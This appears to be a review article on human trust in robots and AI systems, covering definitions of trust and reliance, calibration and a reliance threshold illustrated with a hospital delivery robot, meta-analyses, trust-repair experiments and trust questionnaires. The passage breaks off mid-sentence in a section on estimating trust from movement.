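# Trust in Robots and AI Systems: How It Is Built, Measured, Represented and Designed For

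## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean

Research on trust in robots and AI systems studies when people let a machine act for them, why they do so, and whether they are right to. It began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and has since spread to robotics, computer science and philosophy. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers in the 1980s found that users of early computer decision aids tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong. Operators elsewhere ignored control systems they should have heeded.

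People can rely on automation too much or too little, and both mistakes do harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), one of the most cited reviews in the field, gives an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Human-factors researchers call the crew's mistake misuse and the mill operators' mistake disuse.

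An imaginary hospital robot that carries medicines and samples between wards will help explain the terms. It completes 98% of its trips along corridors but only 80% of its rides in the lift, where closing doors and crowds of passengers sometimes stop it.

### Two definitions of trust

Most of the literature starts from one of two definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about people at work. For them trust means being willing "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts (the trustor) expects the one trusted (the trustee) to do something that matters, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. This willingness grows out of three qualities that the trustor perceives in the trustee:

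- Ability: the skills that give the trustee influence in some particular domain.
- Benevolence: the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity: adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which counts most before they know anything about the trustee.

Ability is specific to a domain, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but still not send her to an important customer. A question about whether you trust someone therefore needs to specify the task. The same applies to the delivery robot, whose trustworthiness differs between the corridor and the lift.

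Trust involves vulnerability, which distinguishes it from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing. She needs little trust because she risks little. Mayer and his co-authors also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person takes a risk when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives.

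Their definition applies only when the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with volition, a limit that matters for machines. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

Lee and See removed that boundary. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either another person or a piece of automation, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They chose an attitude over a willingness or an act because, following a standard model in social psychology, they held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time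 to switch it on. A researcher who equated trust with use would record that operator as distrustful.

Lee and See also adapted the three qualities to machines. Ability becomes *performance*, which is what the automation does and how well. Integrity becomes *process*, which is whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes *purpose*, which is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. For example, a nurse can ask whether a robot's makers meant it to carry blood, even though it makes no sense to ask whether the robot wishes her well.

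The two definitions conflict less than they seem to. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects them. A person weighs the attitude, which the paper calls perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk, and the result is the willingness in Mayer et al.'s definition. In the paper's example, a driver says that she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual road. This can be consistent, because she may think well of the system and still prefer the route she knows.

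Authors sometimes change a definition when they borrow it. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to rely on a trustee over whom the trustor has no control. The original definition applies whether or not the trustor has control.

### Four terms to keep apart

| Term | Meaning | The delivery robot |
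|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The share of cases in which a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions | 98% in corridors, 80% in the lift |
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system: how far it merits trust for a given task in given conditions | High for corridor trips, lower for lift rides |
| Trust | A person's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it | The nurse's expectation that the sample will arrive |
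| Reliance | The behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting it act, whatever the person's attitude | The nurse puts the sample in the robot and walks away |

Reliability is only part of trustworthiness. Suppose two hospital robots each complete 98% of their trips, but when they get stuck, one calls for help and the other sits silently behind a fire door. They are equally reliable, but most nurses would say the robot that calls for help merits more trust. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that a robot that moves among people is not trustworthy if someone has to watch it all the time, even if it is safe and capable, and that its trustworthiness concerns bystanders as well as users.

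People can also trust a system that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is, because they infer what it is like from limited cues. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers may be able to program a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program trust.

Reliance does not simply follow from trust. Everett and his co-authors cite research in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. Similarly, a nurse who has misgivings about a delivery robot may still use it when no porter is on shift. Researchers can observe reliance, but they mostly use questionnaires to measure trust.

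Human-factors papers often write "dependence" where they mean reliance. It is better to reserve "dependence" for cases where one agent needs another's actions, plans or resources to reach a goal. A ward with no porters depends on the robot that carries its samples, even on a day when nobody uses it. A nurse who could walk the sample over may still rely on the robot, but she doesn't depend on it.

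### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Most think trust is reliance plus some further factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern debate, distinguished trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, whereas someone who trusts a friend can be betrayed. A minority hold "risk-assessment" views, in which trusting someone just means relying on them because the risk seems low. Critics object that these views leave no difference between trust and mere reliance.

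*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the clearest case against trusting machines. It replies to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan breaks trust into five components. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, or act from goodwill or commitment to them, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. That leaves only a prediction about performance, which Ryan counts as reliance. He also worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

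In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes the best case that people can trust objects as well as rely on them. He describes a form of trust in which a person stops asking whether something will hold. A person walking on firm ground thinks of other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step, and even when she commits her weight, she relies on the ground without trusting it. A climber can trust a rope in the same way, and this is not just trust in the manufacturer, because the history of that particular rope matters.

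Nguyen accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. People make the things they trust part of their own activity, so a rope's failure can feel like a betrayal, much as trembling hands or a faltering memory can.

Ryan's and Nguyen's positions are closer than they look. Nguyen does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame, and he offers his account as one form of trust alongside the interpersonal kind. They differ on whether a sharp sense of betrayal is enough for something to count as trust when nobody has done wrong. Ryan's point about responsibility holds either way. If the robot loses a sample, the complaint should go to the hospital and the manufacturer. Nguyen describes a condition that safety engineers need a name for, in which the nurse no longer checks whether the sample arrived.

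Everett and his co-authors report a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that people treat AI as something they can trust, but not that they are right to do so. Ryan would call such trust misplaced.

### When to rely on the robot

Whatever the right word for her attitude, the nurse still has to decide whether to hand over the sample. Let *p* be the probability that the robot succeeds, *b* the benefit of a success, *c* the cost of a failure and *h* the value of doing the job by hand, all on one scale. If she relies on the robot, she can expect on average

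*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and if she carries the sample herself she gets *h*. Relying is the better choice when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *h*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *h* + *c*, and so

*p* > (*h* + *c*)/(*b* + *c*).

If *b* = 10, *c* = 40 and *h* = 5, the threshold is 45/50, or 0.9. The corridor is above it at 0.98, and relying there is worth 9 on average, compared with 5 by hand. The lift is below it at 0.8, and relying there is worth 0 on average because the expected gain of 8 and the expected loss of 8 cancel out.

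The threshold moves with the stakes, even though the robot stays the same. Here *b* and *h* keep their values and only the load changes:

| Load | Cost of failure (*c*) | Threshold | Corridor (0.98) | Lift (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean linen | 5 | 0.67 | Rely | Rely |
| Routine sample | 40 | 0.90 | Rely | Carry by hand |
| Irreplaceable tissue | 400 | 0.99 | Carry by hand | Carry by hand |

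So no single reliability figure can determine how much people should use the robot. That also depends on the alternative. If the nurse would have to leave a patient in distress to deliver the routine sample, *h* might fall to −5. The threshold would then drop to 0.7, and even the lift would be worth the risk.

The rule is a variant of a model for decisions made with AI advice, which Q. Vera Liao sets out in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*. In her model, the human's own attempt also has a probability of success, with the same reward and loss as the machine's. Reward and loss then cancel, so the person should go with whichever is more likely to be right. Stakes matter for the delivery robot because the loss from a robot failure varies while the value of carrying by hand stays fixed. Treating that value as fixed is reasonable if a nurse almost never loses a sample and carrying it mainly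 takes time.

Liao also points out that reliance on a language model is rarely a yes-or-no choice. A user may use part of a draft, edit it or take only an idea from it, and the simple threshold does not cover these cases.

### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust higher than the system's trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust".)

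As a simplification, we can treat the nurse's trust as her estimate of *p* for a routine sample. If she puts the lift at 85%, she overtrusts it, but she still carries the sample by hand and loses nothing. At 95% she hands it over and loses 5 units of value per ride on average. If she puts the corridor at 85%, she undertrusts it and loses 4 units a trip. In this model, a miscalibrated estimate does harm only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

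A nurse can also misjudge the robot when she knows its average success rate accurately. Suppose the robot makes nine corridor trips for every lift ride. Its overall success rate is then about 96%, and a nurse who knows only that figure will send samples into the lift, where it fails more often. If trips and rides are equally common, the average is 89%, and she will keep the robot out of corridors where it does well. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it does not follow the system's separate functions.

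Good calibration does not guarantee a good decision. A nurse may know that the lift works 80% of the time and still misjudge how much her own delivery is worth. Wisniewski and her co-authors therefore judge whether the person relied on the system when the actual risks favoured relying. Mehrotra and colleagues instead call trust appropriate when a person's belief about the system matches its actual trustworthiness. Their review of 65 papers found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust" in common use, and researchers often use such terms interchangeably. One paper defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which participants followed the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, which is a measure of reliance.

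### Knowledge representation

Both the nurse and the robot could hold some of these estimates. Knowledge representation is the encoding of facts, goals, beliefs and relations in a form that a machine can reason with. For the delivery robot, a program might encode that lift rides succeed 80% of the time, that this trip includes one, that a lost sample counts as a loss of 40, and that the nurse believes the robot does equally well everywhere. The program could then infer that she is about to rely on the robot where she should not, and have it ask for someone to ride along. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory goes further and treats trust itself as made up of the trustor's goals and beliefs. The robot may also be the trustor. Vinanzi and colleagues include models that a robot uses to judge whether to leave a task to a person, such as one who often drops the dishes.

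## How trust in a robot forms, falls and recovers

The nurse on the delivery robot's ward has some opinion of it before it carries anything for her, and she revises that opinion as she watches it work. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, in a widely used review of experiments on automation, divide the sources of her trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust: her lasting tendency to trust machines in general, which varies with culture, age and personality.
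- Situational trust: the part that depends on circumstances, such as the risk of the task, her workload and how confident she is that she could do the job herself.
- Learned trust: the part that comes from what she knows of this robot and others like it. Some of it precedes their first meeting, because colleagues talk and she may have used a similar machine elsewhere. The rest changes from trip to trip.

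A person's disposition to trust still matters after they have begun working with a robot. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), an experiment in which a robot partner let people down, those with a high disposition to trust were more receptive to its apologies.

### Reputation and first impressions

A bad reputation can keep people from ever trying a robot. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a combat-support robot that reached Iraq in 2007 fully operational. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely. At the other extreme, one bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts.

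Researchers often report the size of such effects as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, lists several results from economic games in which people played with an artificial partner. A good reputation for the partner raised trust by 0.50 compared with a bad one. In another experiment, people who had had a good experience with the partner trusted it more than newcomers did, by 0.38 at the third interaction and 0.52 at the fifth.

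Appearance and manner also affect trust, though less predictably. In experiments from the same list, people trusted a robot more than a tablet (0.63) and an expressive robot more than an inexpressive one (0.49). Women trusted a robot less if it looked at them constantly than if it averted its gaze (−0.55). Each comparison involved 25 to 65 people, too few to support a general rule about faces or eye contact.

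### What moves trust ratings

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into an average. Hancock and his co-authors were among the first to do this systematically for robots. They found 29 empirical papers from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments. Across all factors, the mean correlation with trust was 0.26 and the mean experimental effect was 0.71. The breakdown shows how few studies lie behind each figure:

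| Factor | Mean experimental effect (studies) | Mean correlation (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.71 (11) | 0.26 (10) |
| The robot's performance | 0.71 (2) | 0.34 (5) |
| The robot's other attributes, such as appearance | 0.47 (8) | 0.03 (5) |
| The person | −0.02 (2) | 0.09 (7) |
| The task and team | 0.47 (5) | 0.11 (4) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance matters most to trust. The experimental evidence for this comes from only two studies, which found similar effects of 0.71 and 0.74. The two experiments on the person's characteristics found effects of 0.01 and −0.88, so their average means little. The correlations varied far more than chance differences between samples would explain. Nearly all the studies measured trust only once, by asking people after a single interaction.

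Later work found a larger role for the person. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covered automation of all kinds, with an overall effect of 0.48 across 30 studies of group differences and 0.34 across 16 studies of correlations. Human factors had an effect of 0.49, close to the 0.53 for features of the automation, though their correlation with trust was weaker (0.16 against 0.41). The near-zero result for human factors in the 2011 analysis therefore probably reflected a shortage of studies. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update of that analysis, found that the human, the robot and the context all affect trust.

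McKenna and colleagues examined the role of vulnerability by sorting 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 according to what the person was exposed to: a robot of uncertain competence, a request for personal information, a financial risk, or a large, heavy robot nearby. The average effect was 0.36, or 0.33 without four extreme results. Studies of robots of uncertain competence had the largest average effect, 0.49, and McKenna and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on performance in such situations.

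The data give that advice little support. The four groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.53), and many studies in the first group, including the comparison of a robot with a tablet and the experiment on gaze, did not vary performance. The figure of 0.36 shows that the things researchers tried tended to raise trust in situations where people had something to lose. It does not measure the effect of vulnerability, because the pooled comparisons were not between more and less vulnerable people.

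### How experience changes trust

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust repeatedly as 30 students worked with a four-legged robot. In one task it fetched foam bricks, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. In both tasks, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

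When the students had only read a short description of the robot, their trust in it averaged 65.3 out of 100. It rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after the first successful delivery, then fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after the failure. In the counting task, failure lowered trust by 20.1 points.

A failure changed ratings more than a success did, but this does not prove that people overreact to failure. Someone who expects a robot to succeed learns little from a success and much more from a failure, and formal models of trust can reproduce this asymmetry. The design also limits the comparison, because success always came before failure within a task and was accompanied by a smile.

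Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated robot failures. Their 54 participants each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which placed four of the seven pieces in each puzzle. The robot made no mistakes in the first puzzle and one in each of the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one.

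Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the robot's first failure. The second and third failures made no significant further difference. A simple possible explanation is that the robot's failure rate stayed the same. It had failed on one of eight placements by the rating after the first failure, two of 16 by the next and three of 24 by the third. People who were tracking its success rate therefore had no reason to change their minds after the first failure.

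The experimenters also compared 18 people who saw the same failure three times with 36 who saw three different ones. According to the abstract, losses were smaller when the failure stayed the same, but the difference in trust was not significant (*p* = 0.36). The groups differed in how intelligent they thought the robot was, but only after the second failure. With 18 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

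The kind of failure had a clearer effect, and trust also depended on how severe the current and previous failures were. Tabatabaei and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. In one, a robot that invaded people's personal space lost more trust than one that stopped abruptly or cornered badly. In another, trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions even though the robot's error rate stayed constant. People can get used to a robot's faults and learn to work around them.

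People's reactions to a robot can also depend on whether they see good or bad performance first. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), people teamed up with a robot over four consecutive days. Those who started with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to one that worked properly. The second robot seems to have benefited from comparison with the first, which is known as a contrast effect.

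### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

A robot whose expressive manner earns trust may also raise expectations that it then fails to meet. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men talked with Pepper while a hidden operator controlled it from a script. The robot made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and said the same things to the rest without moving.

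The men chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot tried to change their minds. It behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third it made irrelevant remarks, argued illogically, interrupted the men and asked them to repeat themselves. The researchers measured questionnaire answers, brain activity, levels of the hormone oxytocin and how often each man changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

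Once the errors began, the robot's influence over decisions fell by more than half, and self-reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. The expressive robot's errors also produced more activity in brain regions people use to reason about other minds. Oxytocin, often called a bonding hormone, rose as trust fell. The researchers suggest it made participants more alert to broken social rules.

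The paper concludes that expressiveness makes errors disproportionately damaging to trust. The evidence is less direct than this suggests, because ratings also fell sharply for the still robot. The expressive robot differed in that brain activity predicted oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. Drexel University describes that analysis as exploratory.

Errors also came last in the main experiment, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with a counterbalanced order and found small effects in the same direction. The sample was all male, and the errors were mostly rudeness and bad arguments. People might react differently to a delivery robot that gets stuck in a lift, even an expressive one. The finding that errors reduce both trust and influence is better supported than the claim about charm.

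### Apologies, denials, promises and explanations

After a failure, a robot can say something to win trust back. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives typical wordings. A short explanation was "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery". In a longer one, the robot said that a smudge on its cameras had caused the error and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. In another message, it apologized and promised that the mistake would not happen again. The robot could also deny responsibility.

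On average, messages meant to repair trust in a robot restore little of it. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with no repair. The overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best.

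Studies of trust repair need a comparison with no repair, because trust may recover without any help. In the brick experiment, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task after the sad face and apology. But every participant received the apology, so Naderi and colleagues cannot show how much of the recovery it caused.

In the tangram experiment, the robot responded to its failures in one of three ways. It said nothing; it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and invited the person to fix it; or it named the fault, apologised and, where it could, corrected the mistake. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, both spoken responses earned significantly more trust than silence, and they did not differ significantly from each other. When it had frozen, its response made no significant difference to trust. Both spoken responses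 combined an apology with an admission, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Naming the fault and correcting it added surprisingly little. Earlier experiments that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite found that specific explanations worked better than generic ones, and that robots that corrected their own mistakes regained more trust than those that waited for permission or did nothing. The tangram result may mean that a vague admission is enough when the person can see what went wrong and fix it easily.

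Denial has a poor record of repairing trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, which sometimes did worse than saying nothing. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed at its task or acted dishonestly. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to outside causes.

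In one experiment cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, found that a broken promise lowered trust significantly compared with a general apology.

The reason for a failure can affect trust as much as what is said afterwards. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people followed a human or robot partner into a hazard. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had taken the fastest route despite knowing the risk. The first explanation repaired people's perceptions of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only perceived ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. This response seems sensible, since a partner that puts speed above people's safety may well do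 so again.

Attempts to repair trust become less effective as a robot repeats its mistakes. Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes a study in which Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the University of Michigan, none of these responses fully restored trust after three mistakes.

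Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, have published the design of an online warehouse experiment that will compare a robot's humorous apologies with plain ones after minor and serious errors. They expect humour to help after minor errors, but to lose its advantage or backfire after serious ones.

### When restoring trust does harm

Several of these experiments raised trust without making the robot more reliable. That helps a user only if her trust had fallen too far.

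A questionnaire can record both helpful and harmful trust repairs as successes. For the nurse with a routine sample, the robot is worth using in the corridor but not in the lift. If she starts carrying samples by hand after one bad corridor trip, a truthful explanation that a trolley had blocked the robot's way may persuade her to use it there again, which helps her. If the robot gets stuck in the lift and a charming apology persuades her to keep sending samples that way, the repair harms her.

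In the brick experiment, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s after the apology in the delivery task, while ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. A single trust score would not have shown this difference. The students seem to have liked the robot again without regaining full confidence in its ability.

An admission of error can also justify more trust by itself, as with the robot that calls for help when it gets stuck, but only if the robot reports its errors dependably. In the tangram experiment, each participant saw all three responses, so the robot acknowledged only two of its three failures, and its silence was not a reliable sign that nothing had gone wrong.

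Promises and claims of repair carry the greatest risk because they are statements about future reliability. A message that the camera lens has been cleaned gives the nurse good reason to trust the robot again, provided someone has cleaned it. If the message is only a script, she may rely on a robot that will fail in the same way.

Trusting a robot too little also does harm. If people work around a robot, it may never get the chance to show that it has improved, as the University of Michigan notes in its account of the three-violation study. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust. On the ward, that means fixing the robot's trouble with the lift first and then telling the nurse.

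## How trust is measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe the nurse's trust in the delivery robot directly. They have to infer it from what she tells them, how she treats the robot, or recordings of her gaze and pulse. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser et al., 2021) reviews these methods and describes 16 types of self-report measure, nine behavioural measures and four physiological ones. In terms of Mayer et al.'s model, questionnaires mostly capture how trustworthy a machine seems or how willing a person is to rely on it, while behavioural measures capture the risks the person takes.

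### Questionnaires

A trust questionnaire records how strongly a person agrees with a set of statements, and researchers average the answers into a score. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) found 62 questionnaires in a sample of 173 experimental papers, yet in a third of the experiments, researchers used one they had made themselves. For about half of the 62, the developers had reported no tests of quality or only a check that people answered similar items consistently.

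The most widely used questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). It comes from a US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and was published in a journal in 2000. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Its developers regarded trust and distrust as opposites, so many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12.

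Three other scales divide trust differently. Chancey and colleagues adapted a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to fit Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Schaefer's scale for robots asks what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, covers moral qualities as well as performance, and lets people skip any question that does not apply to the robot.

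| Scale | Items | Dimensions | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues (2000) | 12 | One by design; later analyses favour two, trust and distrust | Consistent answers; disputed structure |
| Chancey and colleagues (2017) | Three of the five groups of items in a 25-item questionnaire | Performance, process, purpose | Consistent answers; a later analysis supported the three dimensions |
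| Schaefer (2016) | 40, or 14 in a short form | Four: performance, behaviour and communication, task, robot features | 630 people over six rounds, but only 102 in the final validation; weak links between items and dimensions |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (2021) | 16 | Performance and moral trust | Not among the 12 scales that Razin and Feigh assessed in depth |

The popularity of Jian's scale has little to do with how it was developed. Its developers had people rate how closely words related to trust, then turned groups of those words into statements. The HRI Scale Database's review *Trust in Automation* (2025) finds it unclear whether they tested the statements themselves. Razin and Feigh point out that the groups also came from ratings of trust between people. When raters had machines in mind, the words grouped differently. "Integrity", for instance, no longer went with "honor",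 perhaps because a machine with integrity is one that is structurally sound. Kohn and colleagues cite Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues' *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* for some evidence that the scale also biases answers upwards.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Averaging all 12 of Jian's items makes sense only if trust and distrust are two ends of one attitude. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together. If there is only one attitude, a single underlying score should account for all 12 answers.

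Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran this test with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. In the videos of bad performance, the car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk without seeming to slow down, and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

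The single-score model fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.157 on a common measure of misfit, where a good model stays below 0.06. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust scored 0.103, which is still too high, but it met the standard on two other measures. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other.

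This is not conclusive, because negatively worded statements tend to group together in factor analyses whatever they are about. Scharowski and colleagues offer some further evidence from people's emotions. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), and negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). But the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words, so wording could have produced part of this pattern too. Reporting the two scores separately avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

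### Do different scales measure the same thing?

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's scale with Chancey's in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. They pooled four experiments in which 129 students did flight-simulator tasks with the help of an imperfect alarm system and filled in both questionnaires. Their analysis separated lasting differences between students from changes in each student's answers over time.

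The two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted all three of Chancey's dimensions (performance, process and purpose), with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none of them. As earlier work suggested, Jian's scale divided into trust and distrust, and Chancey's into its three dimensions.

The choice of scale could therefore change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, students doing three tasks at once reported more trust on Jian's scale than students doing two, but about the same on Chancey's. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's scale but had no effect on Jian's.

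All four experiments came from one laboratory and used the same alarm system, so the scales may agree better elsewhere. In the experiment with cars and chatbots, Jian's trust items correlated at 0.85 with another questionnaire about trust in the particular situation. But those participants had seen one very good system and one very bad one, which spreads out scores and raises the correlation between any two trust scales. The students in the alarm experiments all used the same system, so they had less reason to give different scores.

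Razin and Feigh looked for a common structure behind the many instruments. They sorted the dimensions of the better-tested questionnaires into ten factors:

- Before using the system: faith in technology, familiarity, resemblance to a normal situation, and emotional response.
- While using it: a sense of mutual understanding with the system, belief in its capability, belief that it will support one's goals, and belief that it will follow rules and norms.
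- Overall: general trust and the intention to use the system.

They then pooled results from 15 studies that estimated links between these factors. Capability had a partial correlation of 0.47 with general trust, not much higher than following rules (0.40) and supporting the person's goals (0.37). This gives some support to scales that ask about more than performance. General trust had a correlation of 0.63 with the intention to use a system, after correction for publication bias.

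The proposed structure is a reasonable summary of what people have asked about, but the links between its parts are uncertain. Of the 29 links, 15 rest on a single study. Only nine rest on three or more, and the results varied widely for seven of those. The studies also measured what people intended to do with a system, which may differ from what they would do.

Even a good questionnaire can affect the trust it measures. Experimenters have to interrupt the task to use it, or wait until the end and depend on people's memories. Questions about deception can make people suspicious of a robot they had no doubts about. Repeating a single question disturbs the task less, and some experimenters only ask whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. But this measure is noisier and cannot show why trust changed.

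### Behaviour

Behavioural measures record what a person does with a machine and treat her willingness to let it act as a sign of trust. They can capture every decision without interrupting the task. However, trust is only one of the reasons people behave as they do:

| What researchers record | Usual interpretation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes control back | Low trust | She is confident in her own skill, or has time to spare |
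| She accepts advice or responds to an alarm | High trust | She is too busy to question it, or would have made the same choice anyway |
| She hands over a task she could do herself | High trust | She wants less work |
| She checks the machine's output | Low trust | Checking is quick, or she is bored |
| She stakes money on the machine in an economic game | High trust | She likes to gamble |

Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. To separate acceptance from mere agreement, they can ask for the person's own answer first and count only cases where the machine's advice differed. In one experiment, people lost 30 seconds each time they checked the machine, so that checking had a downside, as it often does at work.

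Response times are harder to interpret. Researchers may infer high trust when a driver is slow to take over when her car requires it, on the theory that she had stopped paying attention, but low trust when she is slow to accept a recommendation, because she seems to be thinking it over. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response times as mixed.

Trust can also affect one behaviour but not a similar one. Chancey and his co-authors studied an alarm system that sometimes missed problems and sometimes raised false alarms. Trust helped explain how false alarms changed people's response to later alarms, but not how readily people took no action when the system was silent.

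Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with a questionnaire, and controlling for workload and risk. Behavioural measures and questionnaires often agree only loosely, which is a good reason to collect both.

### Estimating trust from movement

If a robot could estimate trust from a person's movements, it would not have to stop and ask. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 14 people in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*. Each participant held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. The robot varied its speed, its distance from the person and the height from which it poured. After each new motion, participants compared it with their favourite so far and chose the one that better promoted their trust.

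Motion sensors recorded four main things about the person:

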